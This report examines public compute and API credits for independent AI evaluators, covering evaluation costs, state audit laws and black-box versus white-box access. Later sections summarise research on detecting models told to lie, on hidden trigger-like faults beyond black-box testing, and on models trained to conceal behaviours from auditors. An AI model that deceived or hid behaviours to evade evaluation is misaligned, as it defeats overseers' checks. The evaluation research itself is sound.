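# Public Compute and API Credits for Independent AI Evaluators

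## What independent AI evaluators do and what they need

An independent (or third-party) AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system and is not part of the company that built it. Evaluators assess what a model can do (such as break into a protected computer or coach a novice through a laboratory procedure), how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them, and whether the developer's claims about it are true. They include government bodies, nonprofits, university groups and commercial firms. All of them need access to models and compute, meaning processing capacity, and the companies whose models they test provide much of this for free. American states have begun to write outside scrutiny of AI companies into law, so whether someone else should pay is now a practical question.

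### One evaluation from start to finish

A hacking exercise called "capture the flag" is a good example because the British government uses it extensively and a computer can mark it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British AI Security Institute's first year of testing, outlines the exercise. The evaluator hides a "flag", typically a short string of characters, somewhere in a target computer system, and the model has to find it.

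Before running any model, an evaluator has to decide why it is testing and what exactly it means to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance for third-party evaluators from nine national governments and the European Union, calls what is being measured the "measurement construct". (The guidance concentrates on question-and-answer tests, but many of its practices also apply to hacking exercises.) For example, if the worry is that a model could help an unskilled criminal break into a small firm's server, the construct might be the model's ability to break into such a server with no human help. The evaluator would then assemble, say, 50 tasks covering different sorts of weakness. The tasks need this variety because the AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low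 score in one area is poor evidence about the rest. The tasks also have to be hard enough that the best models do not all pass, and their solutions have to stay private, because a model trained on them would be recalling the answers.

A language model on its own only reads and writes text, in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To let it act, the evaluator builds a "scaffold" around it, made up of tools, a way of prompting the model, and a routine for handling errors. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the target machine and sends back the output, and the model reads the output and writes another command. This repeats until the model submits a flag or uses up its allowance. A single attempt can take many rounds, and every round uses tokens.

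A model's default settings can hide much of what it is able to do. Evaluators therefore spend time on "elicitation", which means rewording the instructions, adding tools, changing settings, and sometimes training the model further on similar problems. They do this on practice tasks rather than the 50 test tasks, because tuning on the test would inflate the score.

The evaluator then does the scored run. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator might allow ten tries at each of the 50 tasks, or 500 attempts in all. If 150 of them end with the right flag, the score is 30 per cent. The precision of that score depends on how the successes are spread across the tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard for the model, the 500 attempts would behave like 500 separate trials, and the standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) would be about 2 percentage points.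 If the model always solved 15 tasks and never solved the other 35, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be about 6.5 points, the same as for 50 trials. Real results lie somewhere in between, so an evaluator with more tokens may still need to write more tasks.

Before publishing, the evaluator reads transcripts to find failures unrelated to skill, such as a broken tool or a model that refused to take part. It also compares the score with a baseline from earlier models or from people attempting the same tasks. It then publishes a percentage, along with the model version, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the baseline. That result supports a fairly narrow claim, and the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. In its pilot scheme, automated tests were a first tier that took a few days to run, and a worrying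 result would trigger one to two weeks of closer manual work. The most serious cases would get several weeks of work, including manual attacks on the model by experts and sometimes a study of how much the model helps human volunteers.

### Who does the testing

The developer tests a model first and has the most access, since its staff can see the model's internals, its training and every unreleased version. But nobody can expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", as California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said when the state enacted two auditing laws in September 2026 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

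A government institute such as Britain's tests models by agreement with the companies, sometimes before release, and can draw on national-security expertise that private testers lack. A contractor tests for a fee from the developer. An outside evaluator, in the strict sense, chooses its own questions and works for neither the company nor the state. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) observes that most third-party assessment relies on public information and on products that anyone can use. Companies that grant more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

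The distinction between contractors and outside evaluators is unclear in practice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testing typically happens because a company opted into it or commissioned and paid for it, and that the company controls the terms either way. Both papers were written largely by people who work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from better terms. But the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on ill will, because whoever holds the model decides who gets access to it.

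### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the model, tokens or compute to run it, skilled staff, and legal permission. A pool is a shared stock of money, credits or compute that an administrator awards to several evaluators. It can supply the tokens and compute directly. The International Network's guidance describes third-party evaluators as often "resource constrained", but leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less compute counts as good practice.

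Access is harder to pool, because a pool can buy only what a company sells to its customers. That is roughly "black-box" access, in which an evaluator sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. A pool cannot buy access to a model that the company has not released, or "white-box" access, which adds the model's internal workings, if the company keeps those private. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much more than white-box access, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

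Funding only partly meets evaluators' need for staff. Money can pay salaries, which support in kind (tokens or machine time) cannot, but it can't quickly produce experienced people. Some of the most informative tests also depend mainly on labour. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model, takes so much human effort that the AI Security Institute usually tested each scenario only once, and more tokens would not have changed that.

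Evaluators need legal permission because testing safeguards means trying to make a model do what its developer forbids, which the terms of use may prohibit. An evaluator who tests without permission can lose their account or face a legal claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", protections for good-faith testers who follow established practice. The administrator of a pool might negotiate a safe harbor for everyone it funds, but only the company or a legislature could grant it.

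### Why closed and open-weight models need different support

A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. How an evaluator can use a given kind of support depends on who holds the weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs them on its own machines or through cloud companies it has approved. Evaluators send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), receive text back, and pay by the token, either in cash or with API credits, which are prepaid or donated allowances. The developer therefore sets the price and limits how fast evaluators can send queries. It can also record their queries and suspend their accounts. If it changes the model, someone who repeats a test six months later may be testing a different model.

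The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on any cluster with enough memory, whether that cluster belongs to a university, a commercial cloud or a national research cloud such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The cost is measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. The evaluator can keep a fixed copy, examine its internals and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, all without the developer's knowledge. However, the weights do not reveal the training data or include the filters and monitoring that a company may put around the model in its own products.

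The kind of public support evaluators need depends on whether the models they test are open-weight or closed. If a government buys a thousand chips for evaluators, they can test open-weight models extensively, but they can't use the chips to query closed ones. To support tests of closed models, the government has to buy API credits from the company being tested, or persuade or compel that company to provide access. The flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that figure most in the recent American debate, are closed.

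### The laws behind the growing demand

Illinois has the strictest audit rule of any American state. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) described its annual third-party audits as a national first. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer grows large enough to qualify. The enacted Illinois text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. It may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in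 the other. Failing to have the audit done can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The audit requirement may create less testing than one might expect. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act by writing a safety framework, following it, publishing the required reports and putting senior people in charge. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" and could probably do much of the job by reading documents and questioning staff, without prompting the model. Disclosure requirements put indirect pressure on companies to have their models tested. A company must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must disclose with each new model the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit rule, arguing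 that it would have private actors making "highly subjective determinations".

California has so far regulated AI evaluators without requiring developers to use them. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor that a state agency has designated as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage one. Developers do have some inducement, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits for compliance with state law from 2029. AB 1405 does not require anyone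 to buy an audit either.

That may change soon. Nine days after signing, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from the start of 2028 to 1 May 2027 and asked for advice on stronger rules. The resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They are not law, but the legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reports support from both the outgoing and the incoming governor. Wiblin is campaigning for the plan, so he may be too optimistic about its prospects.

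Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia has authorised a study of whether the idea is workable. In Congress, under the FRONTIER AI Act as introduced in July 2026, licensed IVOs would assess large developers every six months. Under a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do most of the licensing. Neither had become law by early December. Evaluators can therefore expect more work, but how much of it will involve running models rather than reviewing documents depends largely on legislation that has not yet passed.

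### Who might pay

AI companies already pay evaluators fees and give them free credits. Lately they have also promised places for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to that of its staff. The Illinois and California statutes both allow a company to pay its own assessor. Philanthropists can make grants to evaluators directly or through a pool. Governments can fund their own institutes, buy credits, give evaluators access to public computers, or raise the money from the industry. California's expert panel leaned towards raising money from the industry and proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to finance CalCompute, a planned public cloud, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

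Kalkar and colleagues describe the difficulty as making evaluators financially independent of the companies they assess without burdening taxpayers. People disagree about whether governments, companies or philanthropists should pay for a shared supply of compute and API credits, and whether evaluators using it would learn more, or report more freely, than they do with tokens from the companies they test.

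## What an evaluation costs in tokens and compute

### The cost formula

When an evaluator tests a closed model, the main running cost is the developer's charge for tokens. Four numbers determine it:

cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

Testing one model five times on each of 100 tasks takes 500 runs. If each run uses 2 million tokens, the evaluation uses a billion tokens and costs $10,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

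A question-and-answer test uses far fewer tokens than an agent evaluation, because the model reads each question once and replies. An agent works in steps, and a language model keeps no memory between them, so the scaffold usually sends the whole transcript again each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, the model processes 110,000 tokens over a 10-step run and 1.64 million, about fifteen times as many, over a 40-step run.

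Developers reduce this cost by charging less for "cached" text, which the model has already processed. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, with a 90 per cent discount on cached input and a 25 per cent surcharge for storing text in the cache. Suppose 100,000 of the 2 million tokens in each run of the worked example are output. Without caching, a run costs $24 and the evaluation $12,000. If 1.7 million of the input tokens come from the cache and the evaluator pays the surcharge on the rest, a run costs $9.20 and the evaluation $4,600.

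List price is a poor predictor of what an evaluation costs, because models differ in how many tokens they generate. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Anthropic's model at the same $10 and $50 as Astra. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis' main index, a set of tests the firm runs on every major model, but Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26. Fable 5.1 generated about 78,000 output tokens per task, and Astra about 27,000. An evaluator can't budget accurately for a new model without first trying it on a few tasks.

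The formula also leaves out some costs. Practice runs use tokens, as does a second model that marks the answers, and some tasks need chips even when the model under test is closed. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives figures for two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $8,000 in tokens and another $1,320 for marking. One pass of MLE-Bench, in which an agent trains models to enter 75 data-science competitions, takes 1,800 GPU-hours.

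### Why repeats cannot replace new tasks

An evaluator with more money can add tasks or repeat the ones it has. As in the hacking exercise, how much repeats help depends on how the successes are spread across the tasks. For n tasks with k runs each, the standard error is

√((B + W/k) / n)

where B is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeats shrink only the part that comes from W, while new tasks shrink everything.

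Suppose the model succeeds half the time overall, with B at 0.15 and W at 0.10. The worked example's 100 tasks with five runs each then give a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. Unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 3.9. If the evaluator spent the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points for the same $10,000. Halving the 4.1-point error while keeping five runs per task would take 400 tasks and $40,000, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

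Somebody has to write the extra tasks, though, and check that each one has a solution. Repeating existing tasks avoids that work and measures how dependable a model is. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can drop from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs. That is a serious failing in a customer-service agent, but one success may be enough for a hacker who can keep trying.

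### What published evaluations have cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a project led at Princeton University, gives one of the most detailed public accounts of what evaluations use. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, and their logs hold about 2.5 billion tokens. The average run therefore cost $1.84 and used 115,000 tokens, so most runs were fairly short.

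Even so, they left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected that run to cost about $20,000. On the same benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, with accuracy only two percentage points apart.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analyses a later, larger set of the leaderboard's results. It puts the total cost of 242 agent evaluations at about $46,000, and the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. These figures generally cover a single run of each task. Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times would have raised the original $40,000 to about $320,000.

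Many useful tests are much cheaper. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) gives agents 555 tasks in simulated business software. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 80.7 per cent and cost $4.77 to test, while Claude Opus 5 scored 82.7 per cent and cost $191. Few research groups would need a grant to cover either amount, though neither includes the cost of the simulator or the marking.

Evaluation costs rise quickly as tasks get longer. Epoch AI built the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR, a research nonprofit that tests the most advanced models. It requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. One run took 19 days and cost $2,600. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. If each of the 90 attempts cost $2,600, testing one model would cost $234,000. The real figure is probably much lower, since Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a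 bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines for $251.

The largest recent bill among these examples comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a small nonprofit that tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve runs of that model at different settings, which cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each and about $358,500 in total. Every run exceeded the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy. Under that policy, ARC Prize states costs at retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies, so it may have paid much less than $358,500 itself. The policy also calls for only one run at each setting and lists cost and staff capacity among the reasons for not testing every model.

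Open-weight models are generally cheaper to query than closed ones. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a full run of Artificial Analysis' index cost $547 for the open-weight GLM-5 and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only three points higher. The gap can be much wider. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task at $0.04 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 was also much stronger. Evaluators are therefore most likely to run short of money for tokens when they test closed models, especially the best ones.

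### How the token budget changes the result

An evaluator who can't afford a full evaluation has to run fewer tasks, repeat them fewer times, or allow fewer tokens per run. Running fewer tasks or repeats makes the score less precise, while a tighter token limit tends to lower the score because it stops some attempts that would have succeeded later. Someone who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether the model failed tasks because it couldn't do them or because it ran out of tokens.

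The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's private hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

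Even at the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. So a run that used its full allowance cost less than $1.20 per million tokens, far below the $10 per million in the worked example, presumably because most of the text came from the cache. At $10 a run, 500 runs cost $5,000. A high limit is more affordable than it looks because many runs finish before reaching it.

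The token limit can greatly affect an evaluation's conclusions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, and made the past year's trend about 60 per cent steeper. AISI had used the 2.5-million limit for an earlier estimate of how fast these abilities were growing, so even a well-funded government body had probably been underestimating them.

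A low token limit hurts an agent's performance most on long tasks, which are the ones that matter to an evaluator worried about serious attacks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model AISI tested could finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

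Extra tokens help much less in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with higher token limits on five benchmarks outside hacking. The table shows the average gain over the limits that published evaluations typically use. Where those limits vary, the baseline is the top of the typical range.

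| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

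The two large gains call for some caution. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. On the exam, a model could submit multiple answers, and McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any was right. The gain was 15.5 points when they told the model whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they didn't. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the typical limits were already generous.

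Some studies found that extra tokens did little to raise scores. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, yet a much larger limit barely raised its score. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Cybench scores rose with the token limit, but scores on a test of defensive security work did not. The Cybench results may differ because the two studies used different models, as AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens.

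A better scaffold can also raise a score more than a bigger budget can. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's games for about $26,000. With a scaffold that kept the model's earlier reasoning between steps, it scored 98.6 per cent for about $17,000. An evaluator who had spent more on the first scaffold might never have discovered that the model could score this high.

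One sensible way to set a limit is to run a sample of tasks with a very large allowance and see where the scores stop rising. AISI is developing this idea under the name "minimum informative budgets", along with ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Evaluators can also drop tasks. Hugging Face describes a method that keeps only tasks of middling difficulty, which cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking of the agents. This method suits leaderboards but is much less suitable for deciding whether a model can do something dangerous, because it drops the hardest tasks.

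Evaluators may also have reason to pay the high price early. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, while the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold annually. An ability that only an expensive test can reveal today may be cheap enough for many people to use within a year or two, so evaluators who wait for the price to fall will learn about it at about the same time as everyone else.

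### Whether tokens or staff are scarcer

A team of three evaluators, at an illustrative $200,000 each in annual pay and overheads, costs $600,000 a year. The same money would cover the tokens for 60 of the $10,000 evaluations. That is more than one a week, and each needs someone to design it, tune the scaffold and read the transcripts, so staff are clearly the larger expense for tests of this size. Two exercises a year on the scale of ARC Prize's twelve runs, however, would cost more than the team, at about $717,000 in retail prices.

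The Princeton-led leaderboard probably took far more labour than its $40,000 bill suggests. The paper by Kapoor and colleagues has about 30 authors. If each gave one month, at a cost of $100,000 a year, their time was worth $250,000, or about six times the bill. They report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software. After paying for the runs, they found that one scaffold contained questions from the test and had to discard its results, a mistake that more credits would not have prevented. Human baselines also cost money. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid $115 a session, which comes to at least $57,500 if each person came once.

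METR is the clearest case of an evaluator that is short of people. In an appeal to donors, it described hiring excellent researchers and engineers as the central constraint on its work, and it competes for them with AI companies whose pay has risen steeply. Those companies already give METR free access to their models, so extra credits would free up little money for hiring.

Cash seems to work better than credits for easing the staff shortage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, attributes a successful round of hiring to donors and strong interest from candidates. The hires included researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. The shortage may therefore have eased, though the report is written for supporters and doesn't count unfilled posts. In the same period, METR released Hawk, its software for running large evaluations, for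 anyone to use. Shared software like this saves other evaluators some of the engineering work that credits can't buy.

University groups may have the opposite problem, with capable students and staff but little money for tokens. Hugging Face argues that academic groups, journalists and even government safety institutes now run out of money before technical ability. That is plausible for the most expensive benchmarks, but the article includes no survey of what these groups can spend. The research it cites on the gap between universities and industry covers the size of the models each builds and where PhD graduates go to work. The article also promotes a project for sharing evaluation data, which would be more valuable if the shortage of money were severe.

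In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, made about 23,900 runs, close to the 21,730 behind the Princeton-led leaderboard. But they set each run's limit at between 5 million and 30 million tokens, while the leaderboard's runs used 115,000 on average. Not every run reached its limit, but AISI could afford to see what happened when a model kept going. The Princeton-led team had philanthropic funding and free credits from OpenAI but still had to skip a $20,000 test.

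A $10,000 grant of credits would therefore be much more useful to some evaluators than to others. A university group that already has written tasks and a working scaffold could use it to test another model immediately, while METR would probably prefer the same amount in cash.

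## When more compute can replace deeper access to a model

A pool of credits can pay for as many queries to a closed model as an evaluator can use, but the developer still decides what each query returns and which versions of the model outsiders can reach. More queries can make up for limited access if what the evaluator is looking for appears often enough in the model's answers, but otherwise extra credits help very little.

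### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, every outside test of a leading closed model that they knew of was essentially black-box. They placed "grey-box" access, a partial view of a model's workings, between black-box and white-box. It might include the probability the model gave each word, or some of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, training data and the company's own test results.

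Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't prove that there are none, because some untried prompt might still produce a bad answer. Evaluators also tend to try the kinds of prompt they have already thought of. An evaluator with white-box access can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and follow them towards a failure instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back.

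Part of this argument is about efficiency, and money helps with that. Casper and colleagues point out that some black-box attacks use many queries to estimate gradients, a slow way to get what a white-box evaluator can compute directly. Other attacks are developed on an open-weight model, whose internals the attacker can inspect, and then also work on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. An evaluator with chips and credits could do the same without the developer's help.

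The cost of finding a fault through queries depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, and an evaluator draws prompts at random and always recognises misbehaviour. Then 10,000 prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and 3 million have about a 95 per cent chance. At 1,000 tokens a prompt and the illustrative $10 per million tokens, 3 million prompts cost $30,000, which a pool could afford. For a fault that appears once in a billion prompts, the same chance of exposing it would cost $30 million.

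The theorems in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) generalise this arithmetic. If the number of tests multiplied by the frequency of the dangerous situation is small, black-box testing cannot show whether the model is safe, even if the evaluator adapts each query to earlier answers. If the trigger works like a secret key, an evaluator with realistic computing power can't tell the safe model from the unsafe one. Reading the model's internals avoids these limits, but only if the dangerous situation leaves a readable trace there.

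Cen and Alur (2024) took a milder position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It shows how the system behaves, works with any model design, and carries less risk than deeper access. They did not settle when an auditor needs more, a question Cen has since worked on with two other researchers.

### Measuring the trade-off

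In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much access the probe had to the target model, how many queries it had, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained. For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random choices and scored it on cases that were not in its training data.

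They then drew level curves, each joining all the combinations of access and queries that earn the same score. If a curve includes one point with little access and many queries and another with more access and few queries, an auditor can use more queries to make up for having less access. If adding queries never raises the score, credits won't help. The scores are a lower limit, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

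One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Auditors already do this kind of work, since New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 tiny classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

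One would expect this, because a fairness gap is a difference in outputs between groups. An auditor could even skip the probe and just count the outputs for each group. With 50 random queries per group, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.10, and with 5,000 per group it is at most 0.01. If the system were a language model and each query used 1,000 tokens, those 10,000 queries would cost $100.

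Access mattered far more when the task was to catch a developer cheating. In this test, the developer receives a query but reports the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips while the model's apparent confidence stays about the same. The probe is used to classify the reported response as genuine or fake. Goyal and colleagues score it by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine response. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

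Probes given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of size or number of queries, because a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. On average, adding the classifier's raw numerical output raised the score by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer (the final intermediate stage of the network's calculation) raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added another 0.05. The score with full access was therefore roughly 0.69, averaged over all probe sizes and amounts of data, so even an auditor with that access may do only moderately well. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

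How much access an auditor needs here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the developer swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite prediction. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases, so a probe with access to the raw output caught nearly all of them.

The experiment leaves out an option that a real evaluator might have. If the model is sold to the public, the evaluator can buy queries through an ordinary account and compare the answers with those the developer supplies for the audit. A pool could pay for these queries, preferably in cash, because credits donated by the developer would identify the evaluator. The comparison would only expose a developer who treats auditors differently from customers.

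### Detecting lies

The remaining task used four real open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which a user asks whether a simple statement is true and hidden instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. One of the lies is a reply from Llama that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and classifies whether the reply is a lie. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

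| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Word probabilities and extra transcripts can substitute for each other. An auditor with 1,000 transcripts and the probabilities does about as well as one with 3,000 transcripts and only the text. But an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scores lower (0.90) than one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92). The best results require both many transcripts and access to a hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, adding one hidden layer raises the score from 0.90 to 0.98, so the probe ranks one pair in fifty wrongly instead of one in ten. Adding deeper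 layers improves the score only slightly.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Mistral, the smallest of the four, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.88, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.85. On Qwen, the larger set scored 0.88 and the smaller set with the hidden layer scored 0.98. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be badly wrong for another.

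The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included claiming not to know something when a user had stated a harmful purpose, and giving such a user the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On the multiple-choice lies, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. For probes with access to hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 training transcripts lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. An auditor who wants to catch lies in general would do better to spend money on adding different kinds of lie than on adding more examples of the same kinds.

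### What a grant would buy

A 25-fold larger probe added at most 0.035 in detecting lies, but this doesn't show that compute matters little for the task, because "compute" in the study means the size of the probe, and all the probes are tiny. The largest one for lies had about 30,000 parameters at each level of access, and fitting it at one level took less than half a minute of GPU time on average. Training the probes for the main results took about 3,700 GPU-hours, but mostly because the study repeated every combination so many times. A funder can learn almost nothing from the finding about the value of GPU-hours, and nothing about how many tokens an agent should get for a hacking task, where the British institute found that higher limits changed the results considerably.

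"Data" in the study is much closer to what API credits buy, because it is measured in queries. The amounts are tiny compared with a grant. If each transcript used 200 tokens, 3,000 transcripts would cost $6 at the illustrative price, and $10,000 would buy about 5 million. Nobody knows whether the scores without hidden layers would keep rising over that range. The gains were shrinking by 3,000, but that may be because the transcripts reused the same 300 or so statements for each model. Someone would have to write new statements, just as someone has to write new tasks for a capability test.

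The models were open-weight, so Goyal and colleagues could also get deeper access with little compute. Extracting the internals for the main set of about 20,800 transcripts took 2.4 GPU-hours, on one or two chips at a time. A university group with a small allocation on a public cluster could do the same. Extraction from a closed model would probably take just as little compute, but the developer would have to run it or give the evaluator access.

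The exact amounts of compute that can replace access in these tasks deserve little weight. The classifiers in the fairness and cheating tasks take five numbers as input and have three small hidden layers, so they are much simpler than the systems that worry legislators. The lie-detection task is more realistic, but it covers one kind of audit on models much weaker than today's best. The reason the results differ between tasks probably does apply to more advanced systems. Queries are a good substitute for access when the outputs contain the answer, but a poor one when someone has deliberately kept it out of them.

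### Searching for behaviour that a model hides

Some evidence is more favourable to spending on queries. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent then tried to identify each version's behaviour, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat, and 52 to 58 per cent of the time with tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts. None of the tools that read or altered the model's internals did as well.

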